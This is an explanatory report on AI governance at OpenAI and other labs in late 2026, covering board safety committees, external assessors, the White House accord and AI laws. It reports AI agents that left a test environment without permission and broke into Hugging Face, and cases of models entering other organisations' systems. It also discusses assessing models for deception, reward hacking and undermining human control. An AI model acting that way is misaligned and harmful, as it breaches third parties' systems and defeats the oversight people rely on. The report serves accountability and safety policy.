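The committee's clearest opportunity to delay a release came after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was pausing some model work and delaying its Astra model. By the end of September, it had also suspended training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Both accounts attribute these decisions to the company, and there is no publicly known case of the committee using its power to delay a release.

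That does not prove the committee is idle. Executives may postpone a launch as soon as Kolter raises an objection, so the committee would not need to use its power formally. Or the committee may have approved everything. OpenAI could let outsiders tell the difference, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing a yearly count of the releases the committee reviewed, changed and delayed.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell what criteria the committee uses. OpenAI's safety framework calls for the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security controls, but it does not say what measures would be strong enough. Until OpenAI publishes that standard, outsiders can check only whether the committee met and followed the procedure.

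The committee gained a technical expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined it and the nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains that he joined because he sees a meaningful risk of humans losing control of AI very soon. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable. He should be able to read a difficult test result without asking an executive to explain it. METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, began as a team at the research centre he founded.

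### Who knew before the breach

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to messages seen by The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026).

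OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, describes signals that came later. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

| When | Warning | Who knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Poor monitoring of models during tests | Two employees and top executives | Tests went ahead on schedule |
| Late May 2026 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | The evaluation continued |
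| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity by agents | Responders and on-call staff | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, then the public | OpenAI investigated and brought in METR |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points to the late-May discovery, which gave the company weeks to act.

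No director appears in this sequence. Someone may have told the committee privately, but neither the published emails nor OpenAI's findings, as Sabin reports them, show that anyone did.

The two employees got their warning to the top of the company, where executives turned it down. On-call staff made the June decision themselves. A shorter chain of command would not have helped in either case, because managers along the way had not diluted the warnings. The employees needed a way to take their warning past the executives, and the on-call staff needed a rule about which events they could not decide on alone.

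Directors cannot review every security alert, and most at a large company are probably harmless. But an AI agent that gets onto the internet without permission is unusual enough for a company to decide in advance who must be told. A rule might require staff to stop the test and tell the committee's chair within a day.

The committee's best-known power, to delay a release, would not have suited this problem very well, because the agents escaped during a test and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. Directors could still have asked executives to suspend the test, but they would have needed to see reports about models that OpenAI had no immediate plans to sell.

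According to 杨 (2026), whose *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* retells the *Times* report, employees also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. If so, a committee that relied on Altman for its briefings should have asked Brockman or Stuckey instead.

OpenAI disputes that it was indifferent. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but accepted that its safety work had to improve faster. The *Times*' sources said the company had added no safeguards in response to the emails.

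The emails look more prescient now than when the employees sent them. Executives may have received dozens of other warnings that came to nothing, and the employees do not seem to have predicted this breach. The executives' reply is more damaging than the failure to predict the breach, because they reportedly answered a question about monitoring with a release schedule. A director who saw that exchange could have asked for evidence that the monitoring was good enough.

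AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that some OpenAI staff complained internally about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These earlier complaints make it less likely that the employees in 2026 were the first to find executives unresponsive. They do not show that one known fault went unrepaired for four years, because such complaints concern many different weaknesses.

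### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three over a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company did not publish the specific violations or link them to METR.

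Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. He did not get a fuller explanation of what he had done wrong. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that policies for the investigation were still changing while he worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

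Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had access to for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident because it appeared in her own inbox. She said she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that he had discussed the work with his managers, senior executives and some board members. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

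The researchers also denied leaking information about the Astra model to a news site. They mentioned rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and said OpenAI had never raised this with them. They sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises management on risk) and another advisory council. Among other things, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and to write down how staff may work with them.

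Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. The researchers' account is specific but comes from people defending their conduct, and Wang agrees that she opened a message not meant for her. OpenAI's account is too general to check. The company could be right that the three broke its rules, since a company with valuable secrets needs to control what employees share, even with a trusted nonprofit. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, because METR published a detailed report on the breach, though it depended on OpenAI for the evidence.

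### Staff as a route to directors

The dismissals are poor evidence about what happens to OpenAI employees who warn the board. None of the three says they were dismissed for doing that, and Balesni's contact with directors suggests that some staff could speak to them quite freely. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so open disagreement was common.

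Even if OpenAI was right about all three, their colleagues can still become afraid. They saw the company's main contact with METR leave the building with a security guard but did not see the evidence against him. A cautious employee would probably say less to an outside assessor the next week.

A company can afford to lose some of its internal warnings as long as several people notice the same problem. Suppose five employees each see a danger and would independently report it with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one does so is

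1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

If fear lowers the probability to 0.2, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The true figure could be lower, because people who have watched the same dismissal tend to stay silent together.

If OpenAI's dedicated channels led to Kolter's committee, they could handle safety concerns the way listed companies' anonymous channels to the audit committee handle accounting concerns. A channel that ends with Brockman or Stuckey would not have helped the two employees who had already written to top executives.

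Staff who work with assessors need a different kind of protection. Clear written rules about what they may share would protect them and let the company discipline a real breach without seeming to punish cooperation. The committee could also require its approval before the company dismisses an assessor's main contact during an investigation, just as boards approve the dismissal of the head of internal audit.

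### Terms for four outside assessors

OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, their tests of GPT-5 covered deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other subjects. But a team that sees only a nearly finished model learns little about how the company trains and uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and points out that the Hugging Face breach began much earlier in development.

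On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

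The four assessors will look at model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to undermine human control: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has a team of six on the pilot for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, about four times as much labour as METR put into its study of research speed at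 Anthropic.

Transluce's pilot is shorter and narrower. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The review resembles an auditor's check of a client's measurements, and it could help directors judge how much to trust the scores in their briefings.

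Critics soon compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

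An employee with bad news would have good reason to avoid that process, especially so soon after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. It also said that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

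The right to request a delay is reasonable if an assessor finds a weakness that attackers could use, but whether the delay can continue past a launch matters much more. Directors could read the full report while engineers were still fixing the fault.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over the assessment's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

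A narrow scope makes good news much less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's models undermine human control, that the behaviour would be confined to one of four equally likely stages of development, and that an assessor who examines the right stage detects it 80% of the time. If the assessor examines all four stages and finds nothing, the risk falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

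An assessor who examines only one stage has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of detecting the behaviour if it exists. Finding nothing then lowers the risk only from 20% to about 17%. A director who read "no evidence of subversion" in both reports could easily give them the same weight.

Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, the public might have learned about the disagreement only from the final report, if at all. But an argument on social media is a poor way to settle what an assessor may examine. The Safety and Security Committee could ask both sides for the written scope, question them without other executives present and decide what Apollo should see.

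It is less clear how the assessors' findings will reach that committee. Transluce plans to give its insights to "the company and to the public", and "the company" could mean either the directors or the team whose tests Transluce is reviewing. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for unfiltered communication with the board. Without it, the committee may first hear about a serious finding from the executives responsible for the model.

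## The White House accord and the laws that would go further

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that outside assessors should report to an independent committee of directors. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), along with President Trump. The published terms for assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do not clearly include a right to report to such a committee. The one-page text closely follows the outline of corporate financial control but has almost none of that system's detailed rules.

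### The four layers

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each must set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

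In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links the phrase about hacking to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

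The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), this committee must receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must also make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

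For example, an update might break a filter against cyberattacks. The engineers' monitoring should catch the fault. If it doesn't, the internal team should notice that the monitoring has failed. If that team checks only once a quarter, the outside auditor should tell the directors that this is too slow.

Three checks are much better than one only if they can fail separately. If each of the first three layers independently missed 20% of serious faults, only 0.8% (0.2³) would get past all three. But if the internal team and the auditor both relied on the engineers' test records, a fault missing from those records would get past everyone, and close to 20% of serious faults could go undetected.

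Each layer has a counterpart in the way listed American companies control their accounts:

| Layer of the accord | Financial counterpart | What the financial version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls over financial reporting | Managers assess them every year, and top executives certify the accounts personally |
| Internal team | Internal audit | Under professional standards, the board authorises the hiring and dismissal of its head |
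| External auditor or evaluator | External audit | A licence, independence rules, detailed standards, a published opinion and an inspector |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | Legal power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and a budget for its own advisers |

The internal team is the hardest layer to classify. It would be internal audit if it only checked the controls and reported to directors, but the accord also makes it responsible for getting problems fixed, which is normally management's job. A team that directs the repairs will later have to judge its own work. The accord does not specify whom the team answers to, so a company could comply by giving the job to risk staff under its chief technology officer.

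### What one page leaves out

Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and an auditor finds that it blocks 91%. The filter is working as intended, but if people make 200,000 such requests a year, 18,000 get through. In a financial audit of controls, the auditor would also have to judge whether the design was good enough.

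The accord sets no criteria for that judgement and requires no particular amount of testing. One company could hire a team to attack its models for six months, another could pay for a two-week review of its written procedures, and both could report that they had met the third layer.

Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a safeguard could later audit it. The text does not prevent an auditor from holding shares in the company it audits or selling that company consulting services.

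The accord also doesn't make clear who hires the auditor. It tells companies to "partner with" one, which is odd wording for a relationship in which the auditor is supposed to look for faults. The board committee receives the auditor's report, but unlike an audit committee under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it has no power to choose the auditor, set the fee or prevent a dismissal. As in Gujarat, an auditor who wants to keep the contract may soften the report before the directors see it. The accord doesn't require that directors receive the report before executives can edit it.

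The signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but they do not promise to publish anything. Without at least a published summary, outsiders will not know what an auditor examined or concluded. They may not even know whether a company has an auditor, which was also a problem with New York City's hiring law.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Companies may still hesitate to embarrass a president whose administration buys AI and decides which chips Nvidia may export, but this pressure depends on how much the president cares. A company that falsely told investors or customers that it had an independent auditor could also break ordinary laws against deception, but those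 laws would not require it to hire one.

The accord probably adds little to directors' legal duties. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, and the judge in the second Boeing case left directors wide discretion over business risks.

### Deadlines in December and January

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the timetable at length.

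Each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the technical controls. Stan describes the announcement as a roadmap and timeline, so the controls can come later. Each has also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

At board level, each company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord, so a company that misses the date will not have broken a commitment. Yet this committee is meant to keep the other three layers accountable. The auditors must be in place by 31 December, but nobody has set a date for them to finish.

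The timetable makes a useful first board meeting difficult. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have 31 days before the committee was due to meet. Even an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level takes a few weeks to a few months, so many directors may review compliance before they have an auditor's findings. The company's own minimum standards might also be only days old, too new for directors to tell whether staff follow them. The committee could still use the meeting to approve the auditor's scope and decide who can dismiss the auditor.

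Under the accord, the internal team and the auditor check whether controls work, but under the White House's December statement they are to "monitor model safety". If an auditor watches a company's models every day and raises the alarm when something goes wrong, the auditor has become one of the controls, and someone else must check whether that control works. The difference may just be loose drafting in a short statement, but companies should settle in their contracts whether the auditor's job includes monitoring.

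As of early December, no signatory is known to have publicly named an external auditor hired specifically for the accord. OpenAI has linked its agreements with four outside assessors to the accord, so it may count one or more of them for this purpose. Anthropic could argue the same for METR or Accenture. The accord permits an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, but most of these assessors study particular questions about models. None has publicly agreed to examine all the controls the accord covers.

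The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, could press companies on such details. When Trump announced the accord, he suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and so knows the financial audit system well. But the accord gives the task force no power to inspect an auditor's work or punish a company for hiring a weak auditor.

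### Companies whose founders hold the votes

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for it. The board committee proposed in the draft would have an unusually weak position at Meta.

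In 2025 Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta's shares, but almost all of his carried ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public carry one. His share of the votes was therefore about

(13.5 × 10) ÷ (13.5 × 10 + 86.5 × 1) ≈ 61%.

Even if every other shareholder voted against him, he would still win. He can choose the directors and replace any who displease him. Stock exchange rules exempt companies controlled this way from having a majority of independent directors, although their audit committees must still be independent.

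At three of the six signatories, including Meta, founders can outvote all the other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

An independent committee at such a company can still meet the auditor without executives present, hire its own experts and ask for a written explanation when management rejects a recommendation, if the board gives it the authority. It may persuade the founder, who has more money at stake than anyone else and may not have heard the bad news.

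The founder might, however, understand the report and still want to release the model. The committee can ask the full board to stop the release, but those directors also owe their seats to the founder. They have a legal duty to act in the company's interest and could refuse to support the release. The founder could then replace them at the next annual meeting, or possibly sooner.

Replacing the directors would attract attention, because listed American companies must disclose a director's departure within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must also describe the disagreement. If three members of a safety committee resigned together, it would probably alarm investors, regulators and staff. Resignation is a real check on a founder, but directors can use it only once, and it may come too late to stop the release.

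The accord also doesn't define an "independent" committee. The specific tests in stock exchange rules mostly concern jobs, payments and family ties, so a founder's old friend can often pass them. At a founder-controlled company, a better test would be whether directors are independent of both the founder and the company.

Meta has already worked under a stronger version of this arrangement. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion for privacy violations. The FTC's order required the board to have an independent privacy committee, and only a supermajority of directors could dismiss its members. An outside assessor had to report to the committee every quarter and could not rely mainly on managers' claims. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor.

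In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The agency proposed tougher restrictions, which Meta fought. The assessor could therefore find faults at a founder-controlled company and report them to directors, but in the FTC's view serious faults remained almost four years after the settlement. The accord has a similar committee and assessor, but no regulator that can approve the assessor or punish the company for ignoring it.

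The accord calls for a committee of "the board of directors", but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company's own board. OpenAI will have to decide which board the phrase refers to.

### A first step or a substitute for law

The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies signed it within about a week of the state dinner. Congress took almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and is at an impasse over AI. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

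A voluntary start also lets companies and auditors learn what works before lawmakers set the rules. There are no settled standards for auditing frontier developers, so a detailed law written in September might have required the wrong tests. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who sees the accord as balancing regulation with room to innovate, including on safety.

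The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards as models improve, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators could turn the accord into law with less disruption if companies already have auditors and board committees. The accord may also have the most effect on companies that have done the least so far. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside assessors or plans for them, but a rival with no assessor would now have to find one.

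The signatories and the administration disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", as Zuckerberg did. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as finished and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could delay the law it was supposed to prepare for, because opponents of regulation could argue that the companies have already dealt with the problem.

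Trump has also expressed doubt about outside examination itself. According to Duball, he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. He is right about the difficulty, but it is a reason to set requirements for auditors' skill and access, and the accord sets none.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. An auditor can tell directors that a safeguard is weak but cannot remove the pressure on the company to launch before its competitors.

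Much of the detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, transparent methods and independent reviews of their work. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established firms would gain from such rules, because accreditation brings them business and keeps out cheaper competitors. Accreditation could also exclude small research groups that know more about AI than any accounting firm. But the auditors' commercial interest does not make them wrong, since lawmakers learned the value of independence rules from the Enron scandal, long before anyone sold AI audits.

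An industry body could fill some of the gaps without a new law. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that before the accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing one that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American brokers, examines them and can fine them. Federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to that system. An AI body without similar legal backing could lose a member as soon as it objected to that member's new model.

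Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign. In December Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining these tests with internal testing and assessment by qualified third parties, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. The tests would apply to OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake, but a rule limited to the most advanced models might burden Microsoft's competitors more than its own model developers.

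### What binding rules add

A regulator can act on an assessor's findings even when a founder or a board will not. The rules now in force and the proposals in Congress give governments very different amounts of this power:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor or evaluator whom the company hires | The company's directors |
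| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; signing the code is voluntary | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | The European Commission can restrict sales and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure of any outside evaluators, but no duty to hire one | The state can fine a company that breaks the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | The government could block a dangerous model |
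| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The government could block a dangerous model and limit how fast abilities grow |

The EU's code of practice comes closest to filling in what the accord leaves out. It defines independence for outside assessors and gives board-level bodies a role in overseeing risk. Developers of the most capable models must do their own testing and generally must also have qualified independent evaluators test the models. A developer may skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

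The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are, but a developer could use it to avoid outside evaluation by offering such a low fee or so little access that no good evaluator would apply. The developer would still have to explain to the EU's AI Office why it had no outside evaluator, and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Under the accord, a company that failed to find an auditor would not have to explain why to anyone.

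Companies do not have to sign the code, and Meta refused to in 2025. Those that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they have assessed and reduced serious risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

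SB 53 has stronger requirements than the accord for what directors must be told. A large developer must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must share those concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face breach had used such a channel, the law would have required the company to tell the directors. The accord guarantees that directors receive reports from auditors and the staff who run the controls, but not that they hear concerns from engineers on other teams.

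*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Other states are already writing their own rules. New York's RAISE Act, which also relies largely on disclosure, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law passed in July 2026 goes further by requiring outside audits, although auditors will measure each developer against its own promises.

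All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI was backing in September, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as airliners must be certified. A company would then need an assessor's report to satisfy the government as well as its directors.

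The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most ambitious proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they would not depend on the company's continuing permission. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would give directors a financial reason to read an assessor's warnings carefully.

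Government evaluators would bring risks of their own. Government examiners at JPMorgan failed to stop the London Whale losses, and a government could press evaluators to go easy on a company it favoured. Most of the draft's measures also wouldn't start until 18 months after it became law. A developer releasing a major model roughly every 110 days could release about five in that time. The accord could be useful during that period if companies published enough about their audits for outsiders to judge them.

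None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. The Democrats, Trahan and Schiff's party, won control of Congress in November, which should help. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
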